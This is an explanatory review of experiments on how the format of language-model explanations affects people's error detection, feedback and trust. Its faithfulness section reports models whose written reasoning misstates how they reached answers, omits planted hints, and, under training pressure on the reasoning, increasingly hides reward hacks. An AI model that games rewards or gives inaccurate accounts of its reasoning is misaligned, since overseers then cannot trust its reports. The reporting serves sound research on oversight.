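# How the format of AI explanations affects human feedback and users' trust

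## Explanations, human feedback and how their effects are measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often explain their answers, for example with a numbered list of steps, a quotation from a source or a paragraph of argument. An explanation's format is its layout and structure, as distinct from its content. People use explanations to judge whether an answer is right and, when it is wrong, to say what needs to change. Experiments on explanation format compare how well people do this when explanations are formatted differently.

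Human feedback is any judgement or comment a person gives on a model's output. Its simplest use is to correct a single answer. For example, a reader writes that the answer relies on the wrong timetable, and the model receives that comment along with its earlier explanation and produces a new version. The model itself does not change, so it can make the same mistake in the next conversation.

Feedback is also used to test models. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public website where the French government collects such feedback. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and gives feedback on them before the site names the models.

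Human feedback has its widest reach when it is used for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect judgements from raters, people who judge outputs so that developers can test or train a model, and use these judgements to train a reward model, which gives any output a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. In the usual reward model, if two answers have scores a and b, the probability that a rater prefers the answer with score a is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the raters' actual choices have a high probability under this formula. Through these scores, raters' opinions of the explanations they saw, including their taste in style,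 can affect answers that no person has read.

Language models now supply much of the training data. According to Lambert, they have largely replaced people in writing example answers, but leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people must still establish the correct answers used in tests.

### Ratings, comparisons and comments

A rating is a number given to a single output. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10. A rater who gives a 4 thought poorly of the output, but the rating doesn't identify which part was at fault, and another rater may mean something milder by a 4.

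A preference comparison records which of two outputs a rater judges better. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* notes that developers favour comparisons partly because they assume people find comparing outputs easier than scoring them. Some interfaces also let raters indicate how much better the preferred output is on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert reports that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training. He also points out that the preferred answer may be wrong, since raters sometimes have to choose between two wrong answers.

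Written feedback explains in ordinary language what is wrong with an output and how to fix it. It is the only one of these kinds of feedback that can point to a particular step and supply the missing fact, but it takes more work to collect, and most training methods cannot use a sentence directly. *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) offers one way to convert comments into ratings. A person or a model writes down what an answer lacks, software turns the answer and the comment into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the similarity between the lists becomes the rating. Stranges and Yang found that this produced fewer ties and larger gaps between answers than ordinary numerical ratings. Developers can also look up the comment behind each score, although the reward model still learns from a single number.

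What the rater sees on the screen can affect any of these judgements. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, because researchers have done little work on how small interface changes alter people's behaviour.

### Content, format and wording

Suppose a ferry timetable lists a 50-minute crossing, with the first departure at 8:30 on weekdays and 9:30 on Sundays. Someone asks a model when the first Sunday ferry arrives, and it answers 10:20. Here is one explanation of that answer in two formats.

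| Numbered steps | Subquestions |
|---|---|
| 1. On Sundays the first ferry leaves at 9:30. | When does the first ferry leave on Sundays? At 9:30. |
| 2. The crossing takes 50 minutes. | How long does the crossing take? 50 minutes. |
| 3. 9:30 plus 50 minutes is 10:20. | What is 9:30 plus 50 minutes? 10:20. |

Both columns have the same content, two facts and one addition. Quoting the timetable would add content called attribution, which means quoting the source text or pointing to it. Wording can also vary while the facts and layout stay the same. A reader may well treat "The ferry certainly arrives at 10:20" differently from "I think the ferry arrives at 10:20".

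Real experiments rarely separate the three this cleanly. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 participants and kept only problems that the model answered correctly in all six. But each format needed its own instructions to the model, and the researchers acknowledge that differences in length, detail and wording may partly come from those instructions. In such a study, an apparent effect of format may be partly an effect of content.

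### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the model's answer. An explanation can be easy to read and correct in every line but still be unfaithful. The issue comes up most often with chains of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. In a simple picture from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), information in the faithful case flows from the question through the written reasoning to the answer. In the unfaithful case, the answer comes directly from the question, and the written reasoning is plausible but plays no part in producing it.

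In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) break faithfulness into four conditions. The steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning given, the explanation must leave out no critical cause, and the reasoning must meet standards such as logical correctness. They treat the last condition less strictly because an explanation can accurately describe bad reasoning. They also don't require an explanation to list every internal computation.

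Barez and colleagues give the example of the sum 36 + 59. Researchers who traced the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. In other experiments, researchers planted an answer in the prompt as a hint and checked whether the model mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with hints can overstate the problem, but the tests still show that readable reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

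It can also be hard to see which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by restarting a model many times just before and just after the step and comparing how often it reached its original final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in almost the same words, that it might have made an error. One remark changed nothing, while the other uncovered a wrong sign in a point's position and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that read only the text could only partly identify the important steps. The experiment did not test whether people would do better.

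Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the written reasoning and was not part of any production model. During the run, the share of reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly) that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of reward hacks stayed roughly constant.

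How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. A passenger who only needs the arrival time can check the ferry explanation against the timetable, and a valid argument is enough even if the model reached 10:20 some other way. But for someone trying to repair the model, correcting a step that never influenced the answer may have no effect. To address this, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *What if you said that differently?*, a study of five formats, have the model write a rationale, an explanation that comes before the answer, and then answer from the question and the rationale alone, without the source passage. This ties the answer more closely to the text that people correct, though it doesn't reveal how the model arrived at the rationale.

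Simple classifiers leave less room for unfaithful explanations, since a program can display most of the calculation. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) proposed an exchange in which a program explains its predictions and the user explains corrections back. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) applied this idea in EluciDebug, a mock email program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball. It showed which words had affected a prediction and how strongly, and users could add words, delete them or drag a bar to change their weight. The design required explanations to be "sound", meaning true of the underlying model, an early form of what researchers now call faithfulness. Forty participants used this version for half an hour, while 37 used one without explanations and could only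 label messages. The group with explanations scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked, and each of their actions improved it up to twice as much. The labelling group, which had labelled about four times as many messages, did better in one comparison, where the researchers let the classifiers use every word in the labelled messages. It reached 0.94 on F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.87 for the group with explanations.

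### Outcome measures

EluciDebug's users could change the classifier's weights directly, but a person who comments on a language model's explanation changes only text. The comment may fail at several stages before it improves the answer, so researchers measure several outcomes. In the table below, the flawed ferry explanation uses the weekday departure time, 8:30, in step 1 and ends with an arrival at 9:20.

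| Measure | What researchers count | In the ferry example |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Flawed explanations in which a reader reports an error | The reader says something is wrong |
| Error localization | Flawed explanations in which a reader names the faulty step | The reader picks step 1 |
| False alarm | Correct explanations in which a reader reports an error | The reader objects to the 10:20 version |
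| Edit accuracy | Revised rationales that carry out the feedback | Step 1 now gives 9:30 |
| Repair rate | Wrong answers that become right after the feedback | The answer changes to 10:20 |
| Over-reliance | Wrong answers or advice that a reader accepts | The reader plans for 9:20 |
| Under-reliance | Right answers or advice that a reader rejects | The reader refuses to believe 10:20 |
| Self-reported understanding and trust | Readers' own ratings on a scale | The reader ticks "very likely to trust" |

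Several of these measures are uninformative on their own. A reader who objects to every explanation detects every error but also raises a false alarm on every correct explanation. Reliance measures also need to be read together. If a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and a user accepts them all, the user has the right answer 80% of the time and never under-relies, but accepts all 20 wrong answers. A format that makes this user suspicious of every answer will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Trust calibration, meaning how closely acceptance matches correctness, improves only if the user gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

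Self-reports should be interpreted with particular care, because a person can say that an explanation inspires trust without having decided whether to accept an answer. Malaviya and colleagues collected ratings of understanding and trust only for correct answers. High ratings are encouraging for users of a reliable model, but they do not show whether the same format would also lead people to trust a wrong answer.

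In practice, an explanation format can do well on one measure and badly on another. Lim and colleagues put a single error in some explanations and left others correct. With a format that splits a problem into ordered subproblems, participants found the faulty step in 90.5% of cases, close to the best result in the study. But this format also led to the most false alarms, with participants reporting errors in 20.8% of correct explanations, compared with 7.7% for a plain chain of thought. The format that most participants preferred overall, a plan followed by its execution, had the second-highest false alarm rate, at 19.2%. Each participant judged each format only once in this task, so each rate is based on fewer than 50 judgements, and a few different answers would change it noticeably. Although the percentages are rough, they are enough reason not to use preference as a substitute for accuracy.

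On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, Malaviya and colleagues asked people working in healthcare to comment on rationales that had led to wrong answers. When the rationales were made of quoted sentences, the model carried out the feedback in 71% of cases (edit accuracy), but only 15% of the answers became right (repair rate). A comment may fix one flaw and leave another, or the model may draw the wrong conclusion from a rationale that now contains all the necessary information. Participants found the quoted-sentence format the easiest to comment on, but across formats, how easy they found commenting did not match how well the feedback worked.

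A revised answer can fix the problem a user pointed out and still be rated worse than another revision. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers that a model had revised with and without a user's feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed the targeted problem more often, but in most settings a language model acting as judge preferred the ones made without it. A developer who relied on that judge alone could conclude that the feedback had made the answers worse.

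## Five formats for explaining the same answer

Malaviya and colleagues (NAACL 2024) split their question-answering system into two calls to the same language model. One writes the rationale, and the other answers the question without seeing the passage.

### How the answer depends on the rationale

Let X stand for the passage and question, R for the rationale and Y for the answer. The probability that the system produces a particular rationale and a particular answer is

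P(Y, R | X) = P(Y | R, X) P(R | X)

This is a rule of probability and holds for any system. Malaviya and colleagues then assume that, given the rationale, the passage has no further influence on the answer. (They count the question as part of R.) The equation becomes

P(Y, R | X) = P(Y | R) P(R | X)

This assumption would be doubtful for a model that writes its explanation and answer in a single call, because the passage is still in the model's input when it writes the answer. The two-call design makes the assumption true because the answering call doesn't receive the passage. In the ferry example, that call would have no timetable, so correcting the departure time in the rationale should also change the arrival time.

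The rationale still doesn't fully determine the answer, because the answering call can also draw on what the model learned in training. For example, it might name the right figure from a well-known myth even if the rationale left her out. A drawback of the design is that the answering call doesn't see details the rationale omits, even if the passage states them plainly.

### One question in five formats

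The paper's worked example is a passage about Eshmun, the Phoenician god of healing. Astarte sees the young Eshmun hunting and pursues him until he mutilates himself and dies. In the next sentence, "the grieving goddess" revives him. The question is who revived Eshmun, and to answer it a reader must work out that the grieving goddess is Astarte. The table gives shortened, reworded versions of the rationales.

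| Format | Rationale for the Eshmun question |
|---|---|
| Marked-up quotations | "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun and transported him [Eshmun] to the heavens" |
| Annotated report | Quotation about the hunt, with the note that Astarte saw Eshmun in the woods. Quotation about the revival, with the note that Astarte was the goddess who revived him. |
| Procedural plan | 1. Extract the sentences about the hunt and the revival. 2. Identify the person who revived Eshmun: "the grieving goddess". 3. Identify "the grieving goddess": Astarte. |
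| Subquestions | Who saw Eshmun's beauty and set off the events that led to his death? Astarte. A later subquestion links her to the grieving goddess. |
| Decision tree | Does the text mention a deity grieving after Eshmun's death? If yes, is that deity Astarte? If yes, the answer is Astarte. If no, the text does not name the person. |

The marked-up quotations come from earlier work by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues. Words in brackets replace or explain pronouns and vague phrases so that each quoted sentence makes sense on its own. The annotated report looks like a document in which a reader has highlighted phrases and written in the margin. A procedural plan can use only four operations: extract sentences, clarify a term in the question, clarify a term in the plan, or find a person or thing by answering a subquestion. A decision tree consists of yes/no questions and shows the branches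 that lead to wrong outcomes.

Malaviya and colleagues describe the formats by four properties.

| Format | Attribution | Exposed reasoning | Fixed order | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked-up quotations | Yes | No | No | No |
| Annotated report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procedural plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subquestions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision tree | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

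Every format that exposes the reasoning also puts it in order, so the study's results can't separate the effects of these two properties. Subquestions and decision trees have identical entries, although they look quite different.

The prompts also affected how much each rationale could contain. A marked-up quotation could include only one or two sentences, while an annotated report could use up to five phrases from anywhere in the passage. The prompts for plans and decision trees included an instruction not to answer the question directly. As in the study by Lim and colleagues, the formats therefore differed in content as well as layout.

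### Accuracy before any feedback

The researchers used 2,418 questions from Quoref and 1,000 from PubMedQA. Quoref has general passages and questions that depend on working out what a name, pronoun or description refers to, as in the Eshmun example. The researchers counted a Quoref answer as an exact match if it had the same wording as the reference answer. PubMedQA has yes, no or maybe questions about abstracts of medical research, such as whether vitamin D deficiency is related to the development of osteochondritis dissecans, a joint disorder. Many of these questions require specialist knowledge.

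Both calls used gpt-3.5-turbo, a model from the early days of ChatGPT. The researchers put worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model further, a method called few-shot prompting. For each question, a search program picked similar examples from a set of 100 hand-labeled ones, and usually three to five fit in the prompt. The researchers set the model to choose its most probable continuation, so chance should play little part in the differences between formats.

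| Format of the rationale | Quoref, exact match | PubMedQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (answer directly from the passage) | 70.3% | 69.3% |
| Marked-up quotations | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| Annotated report | 60.3% | 70.2% |
| Procedural plan | 66.1% | 68.3% |
| Subquestions | 54.3% | 68.9% |
| Decision tree | 68.6% | 46.7% |

Every format lowered the exact-match score on Quoref. Subquestions lowered it by 16 percentage points, or nearly 390 questions, and decision trees by less than two points. Exact match overstates some of the gaps because it marks a correct answer as wrong if the wording differs. On a score that gives credit for overlapping words, plans and decision trees both scored about 77%.

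Decision trees had been the best of the five formats, but on PubMedQA they were by far the worst. Malaviya and colleagues describe the two-stage approach as better than direct answering on this test, but the results give little support for this. The annotated report scored higher than direct answering by nine questions in a thousand, and the other four formats scored lower.

The four properties cannot explain these results, because decision trees and subquestions have the same properties, yet decision trees did 14 points better on Quoref and 22 points worse on PubMedQA. The difference is probably due to how a tree lists its branches, since it can show what would follow from "yes" and from "no" without indicating which is true. This does little harm in the Eshmun tree because only one branch contains a name. With a medical yes/no question, each branch can end in a plausible answer, and the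 answering call does not include the abstract needed to choose between them.

Changing the format therefore changed the answers as well as their presentation. Switching this system from subquestions to decision trees would change many of its answers, and on Quoref more of them would be right. If researchers then asked people which version they trusted more, the versions would differ in accuracy as well as layout. Malaviya and colleagues avoided this by collecting feedback only on questions that all five formats had got wrong, and trust ratings only on questions that all five had got right. This makes the comparisons fairer, but it leaves out every question that some formats got right and others got wrong.

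### Required formats and newer models

Since gpt-3.5-turbo is several generations old, its large losses may not carry over to newer models. Top PubMedQA scores have changed little. *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of models on medical questions, reports a best score of 81.6% for 2026, against 81.2% for GPT-4 in 2023. According to *Jev in Medicine* (2026), the recent model GPT-6 Sol scored 78.2% on 500 PubMedQA questions when it reasoned before answering and 76.6% when it did not. Extra reasoning seems to add little on this test, so a format that prompts more of it would probably raise scores only slightly, but one that hides or confuses the evidence could still lower them a lot.

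Lim and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they used GPT-5, a 2025 model, to prepare their six formats. The model answered only 27 of the 140 candidate problems correctly in all six. Format didn't necessarily cause the errors in the other 113. Some problems may have been too hard in every format, and the researchers used a setting that allows random variation, so even six runs in one format would sometimes have disagreed.

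Larger experiments have tested formats that software can read, such as JSON, in which a model puts its reasoning and answer into labelled fields. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free writing with four such formats on mathematics, science and logic questions. Asking for a format lowered average accuracy in all six open-weight models, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Among the four commercial models, the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained 1.2 to 2.5. GPT-5.4 nano gained 13.5 points on logic puzzles with JSON, apparently because the template led it to work through the constraints more reliably.

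*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested a template with more demanding fields, closer to the five rationale formats. The model had to restate the problem, list the known values, choose an approach, and solve and check each step. On 100 hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7% with the template and 89.3% with an ordinary chain of thought. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% with the chain of thought to 52.5% with the template, largely because almost half of its responses hit the length limit before they were finished. With four times the space, it scored 84.0%. When Fan asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose, under the original limit, Haiku scored 80.7%.

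Fan concludes that models with spare capacity can handle a demanding format. The evidence is weaker for the strongest models than for Haiku. Two later runs of Sonnet with the full template scored only 60% and 63%, which Fan attributes to changes in the commercial service. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, but this was a net difference of seven problems out of 133 and could be chance. Fan also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

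### Where the loss comes from

A developer can request a format in the prompt or enforce it. At each step of the model's writing, enforcement software blocks any continuation that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva et al., 2026) proves that enforcement cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the correct answer fits the format. Suppose a model would give the correct answer with probability 0.6 and an output in the wrong format with probability 0.2. Blocking the wrong format raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. In the paper's tests on eleven models with public weights, most of the apparent harm to accuracy came from differences in the prompts and in the formats requested.

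Lee and colleagues also traced most of the loss to the request, but when they enforced XML, another format with labelled fields, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing JSON lowered scores by 25.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B but by only 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B. These results may be consistent with the proof, which holds the reasoning fixed, because enforcement can still do harm if it changes the reasoning or cuts it short.

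All five rationale formats shape the model's reasoning, which Nguyen and colleagues show can help or hurt, depending on whether the format rules out more bad lines of reasoning than good ones. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped in their tests, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 6.6 points on one set of competition problems. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar split on a planning task, where two prescribed styles of reasoning helped GPT-5-Thinking but hurt GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

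Attribution can also reduce accuracy. In *OmniTrace* (2026), researchers asked Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that handles text, sound and video, to cite a source after each sentence. Its accuracy on video questions fell from 72.3% to 55.3%. This result covers only one model and one kind of task, but it is a reason to test whether citations lower accuracy before adding them to make answers easier to verify.

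The most reliable remedy is to let the model reason freely before it has to follow a format. Lee and colleagues had models answer in ordinary prose, then used a second call to convert the answer into the required format. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Leaving room for free text within the format avoids the second call. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a strict template for logic problems in which every part begins with an open reasoning field. Accuracy with this template roughly matched or slightly exceeded accuracy with an ordinary chain of thought.

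Converting a finished answer is less suitable when people are supposed to correct the explanation. The model has already chosen its answer, so correcting the formatted version doesn't affect it. Malaviya and colleagues put the formatted rationale before the answer, which lets a correction affect the result but also makes accuracy depend on the format. A developer could combine the two approaches by having the model reason freely, write a formatted rationale and then answer from that rationale alone, but the model would then answer without any facts the format had left out.

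## Which formats help people find errors

No format makes a model right every time, so readers still have to notice when an explanation is wrong. Two experiments on which formats help them do this seem to contradict each other. A plain chain of thought was the worst of four formats in one experiment and the best of six in the other.

### Interactive displays of the same solution

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed people four- to seven-step solutions to problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the solutions and tagged the facts, steps, formulas, calculations and variables in them. A second call to a language model then put the tagged content into a fixed template for each format. This kept the content more consistent across formats than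 prompting a model separately for each one would have.

The baseline was a plain chain of thought, with the steps printed one after another. The interactive text version showed the steps one at a time, with buttons for moving forward and back. Interactive pseudo-code wrote each step like a line of code and kept a running list of the variables' values. The interactive graph drew each quantity as a box and each operation as a line between boxes. In the ferry example, the boxes for 9:30 and 50 minutes would both lead to a box for 10:20.

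The researchers planted nine types of error, including miscalculations, wrong units and missing steps. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities, randomly assigned each to one format, and excluded four whose completion times were unusually short or long. Each student judged whether ten solutions were correct and named the faulty step in any that seemed wrong. Verification accuracy is the share of solutions that students judged correctly.

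| Format | Verification accuracy | Error localization | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than the plain one on accuracy and localization, after correction for multiple comparisons. They did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy, so the study doesn't establish that a graph is better than interactive text. It also doesn't show that any format saves time. The graph group was about seven seconds faster than the plain group, but the standard deviation within each group was around 40 seconds, and no two formats differed significantly in time.

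Zhou and colleagues' statistics contain some apparent mistakes. They report the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for accuracy, localization and time on the Kruskal–Wallis test, which uses ranks to check whether some groups tend to score higher than others. Three different outcomes would almost never produce identical values, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. One follow-up test on localization also has a U value of 300.8, although U can only be a whole number or end in .5. The other follow-up tests have separate, plausible values that favour the interactive formats, but confirming those results would require reanalysing the raw data.

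### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

Each student saw nine flawed solutions, one for each type of error, and one correct solution. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any of the four groups. Verification accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well students could tell correct solutions from flawed ones. Scoring below 90% doesn't mean the students did badly, because they presumably didn't know the proportions.

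If d is the share of flawed solutions that a group flags and f is its false alarm rate, then

accuracy = 0.9d + 0.1(1 − f)

Suppose about 90% of the solutions are flawed. A group that flags 72% of the flawed solutions and 10% of the correct ones would be about 74% accurate. A more suspicious group that flags 88% of the flawed solutions and 36% of the correct ones would be about 86% accurate. These totals are close to the real results for plain text and the graph. But if only half of the solutions were flawed, the first group would score 81% and the second 76%. The students who used the graph may therefore have scored higher partly because they were more suspicious, rather than better at judging solutions.

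The localization results suggest that suspicion isn't the whole explanation. A suspicious reader who guessed at random among four to seven steps would find the error only 14% to 25% of the time. The graph's lead was larger on localization (19 points) than on accuracy (12 points), so the interactive displays probably helped students see where the mistake was. How often each format led them to reject a correct solution is much less clear, because with about 31 students per format and one correct solution each, a single student's answer changes the false alarm rate by about three percentage points.

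Zhou and colleagues say they used the uneven mix because a balanced test of all nine error types would have needed 18 solutions and tired the participants. But they could have kept the test at ten solutions, five of them correct, by giving different participants different types of error. Each format would then have had about 155 judgements of correct solutions instead of 31, and still about 17 judgements of each type of error.

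Another difficulty is that the interactive formats changed several features at once. They placed the problem in a panel beside the explanation, summarised its key numbers and gave each variable its own colour. Interactive text had these aids too, although its steps were still ordinary sentences. Accuracy was seven points higher with it than with the plain version, so more than half of the graph's advantage appeared without a graph. Some of that gain may have come from the summary, which lets a reader check a figure without searching the problem for it. The summary is extra content, so its effect is not purely due to format.

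### Colour and the mix of right and wrong answers

*HoT* (2025) tested highlighting by itself. In HoT, short for "highlighted chain of thought", a model marks key facts in the question and the places where its answer uses them. The researchers took 120 real model answers to maths and reading questions, half right and half wrong, and made a plain copy of each by removing the highlights. Then 63 students each judged ten answers, with or without highlights, and had up to two minutes per answer.

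Highlights made students faster and more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer on average, compared with 62 seconds for those without. They recognized more of the right answers (84.5% against 78.8%) but fewer of the wrong ones (54.8% against 72.2%). Results varied a lot between students, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

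Whether highlights appear to help depends on how many of the answers are right. The table below applies the measured rates to three mixes of right and wrong answers.

| Share of answers that are right | Accuracy with highlights | Accuracy without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues | 57.8% | 72.9% |
| 50% | 69.7% | 75.5% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 78.2% |

Students judge more answers correctly with highlights once more than about three-quarters of the answers are right, but they still accept more of the wrong ones. Among 900 right and 100 wrong answers, students with highlights would reject about 140 of the right ones instead of 191, but would accept 45 of the wrong ones instead of 28. Highlights might suit someone who wants quick help with an unimportant question, but they would be a bad choice for a rater whose job is to catch mistakes.

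In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people detected errors better when explanations combined coloured variables with other aids. Colouring variables may work differently from highlighting facts, or the other aids may have outweighed any harm from the colour.

The calculation also assumes that people judge an answer the same way regardless of how common errors are, which may not be true. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. When 90% were cancerous, they labelled more than half of the healthy cells as cancerous. Psychologists call this shift in judgment the prevalence effect.

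Majority votes did not remove the bias. If each person is less than 50% likely to judge a certain kind of image correctly, a larger group is even more likely to get it wrong. When Epping and colleagues combined up to seven judgements per image, misses became more common in the 10% condition and false alarms in the 90% condition.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling app. Participants received feedback on some images, which had known labels. In the other images, the share of cancerous cells stayed at 20%. When the researchers raised the share in the feedback images from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. What people had recently seen therefore changed their judgements.

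People may not judge written reasoning the way they judge cell images, and ten solutions give them little chance to learn how common errors are. But if the effect carries over, people will be more suspicious when most solutions are flawed and less suspicious when a model is usually right, so they would catch fewer errors in everyday use than in these experiments.

### Six ways of writing out the reasoning

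Lim and colleagues compared formats that differ in how the model organizes its reasoning. Participants read the following six without interactive aids:

- **Direct answer:** the prompt doesn't ask for any reasoning.
- **Plain chain of thought:** the prompt tells the model to think step by step.
- **Self-consistency:** the model produces several chains of thought, and the majority answer appears with a score for how many agree.
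- **Plan-and-Solve:** the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
- **Least-to-Most:** the model divides the problem into smaller problems and solves them in order.
- **Buffer of Thoughts:** the model takes a general template for that type of problem and applies it.

The study used 27 problems, nine each from GSM8K, HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several texts, and BBH, a set of logic and symbol puzzles. It included only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, so the model's own errors couldn't make one format seem harder to check. But this selection favours problems that are easy for the model, so the results may not apply to harder ones, where people have more errors to find.

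The researchers planted errors in explanations of nine of these problems. Each participant judged explanations of one problem in all six formats, some flawed and some correct, in random order. The table gives the counts. The last column covers only flawed explanations for which the participant named a step.

| Format | Flawed explanations flagged | Correct explanations flagged | Right step named |
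|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 |
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 |
| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 |
| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

Self-consistency has larger counts because participants judged three chains each. Plain chain of thought had the best localization, at 95.5%. Plan-and-Solve reached only 57.1%, although it was the overall favourite with 13 of 50 votes (26%). Plain chain of thought and Least-to-Most got 11 votes each.

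The false alarm results are too weak to rank the formats. The lowest rate was 2 in 26 and the highest was 5 in 24, a difference of three judgements. Lim and colleagues report no significance tests, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.24 for this pair. If the two formats produced false alarms equally often, a result at least this unusual would occur about a quarter of the time. The researchers also counted "I cannot determine" as a flag, so some of these false alarms may have come from participants who were unsure.

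The mix of problems also differed between formats. For HotPotQA, the researchers planted errors only in Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, because in the other formats they couldn't cleanly change a fact without changing the source text. The chain-of-thought explanations for HotPotQA problems were therefore always correct. A difference in false alarms between formats could partly reflect which problems people read.

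The evidence on localization is stronger. Among participants who noticed the error and said where it was, 21 of 22 picked the right step in chains of thought, compared with 12 of 21 in Plan-and-Solve explanations (p = 0.004 on the same test). When the other participants are included, people found the right step in 21 of 24 flawed chains of thought (88%) and 12 of 24 flawed Plan-and-Solve explanations (50%). The gap is still large, but six formats allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and with that many, a large gap is more likely to appear somewhere by chance.

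Least-to-Most has plenty of structure, but people located errors in it almost as well as in the plain chain of thought, so the results don't show that structure in general makes errors harder to locate. People were worst at locating errors in Plan-and-Solve and Buffer of Thoughts, which both describe a method before applying it. The same quantity or operation can therefore appear twice, and a reader may notice that something is wrong but blame the wrong place. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment didn't test why the formats differed.

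People flagged 92% to 96% of the flawed explanations, depending on the format. Even with the direct answer, they flagged 25 of 26. Detection rates may have been high because participants saw the same problem six times, so someone who had just read a correct explanation could notice that the figures in the next one were different. The random order prevented this from consistently favouring one format, but the repetition probably made errors easier to detect in all of them.

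Participants who found the right step often misidentified what was wrong with it. They chose the right type of error in 10 of 21 cases with the plain chain of thought, 11 of 19 with Least-to-Most and none of 12 with Plan-and-Solve. Some options, such as a missing step and an incorrect assumption, were hard to tell apart. Even so, the low scores are a concern for written feedback, because people who comment on the right step may still ask for the wrong correction.

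### How the two sets of results fit together

The results of the two experiments are compatible, because plain chain of thought is the only format they share. Zhou and colleagues compared it with interactive displays of the same solution, while Lim and colleagues compared it with other ways of writing the reasoning. Plain chain of thought could easily be harder to check than interactive text and easier to check than a plan followed by its execution.

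The two studies also emphasize different outcomes. Nine in ten of the solutions in Zhou and colleagues' study were flawed, so the accuracy they report mainly measures how well people detected errors. Lim and colleagues found almost no difference between formats in detection, and they base their case for the plain chain of thought mostly on how well people located the errors.

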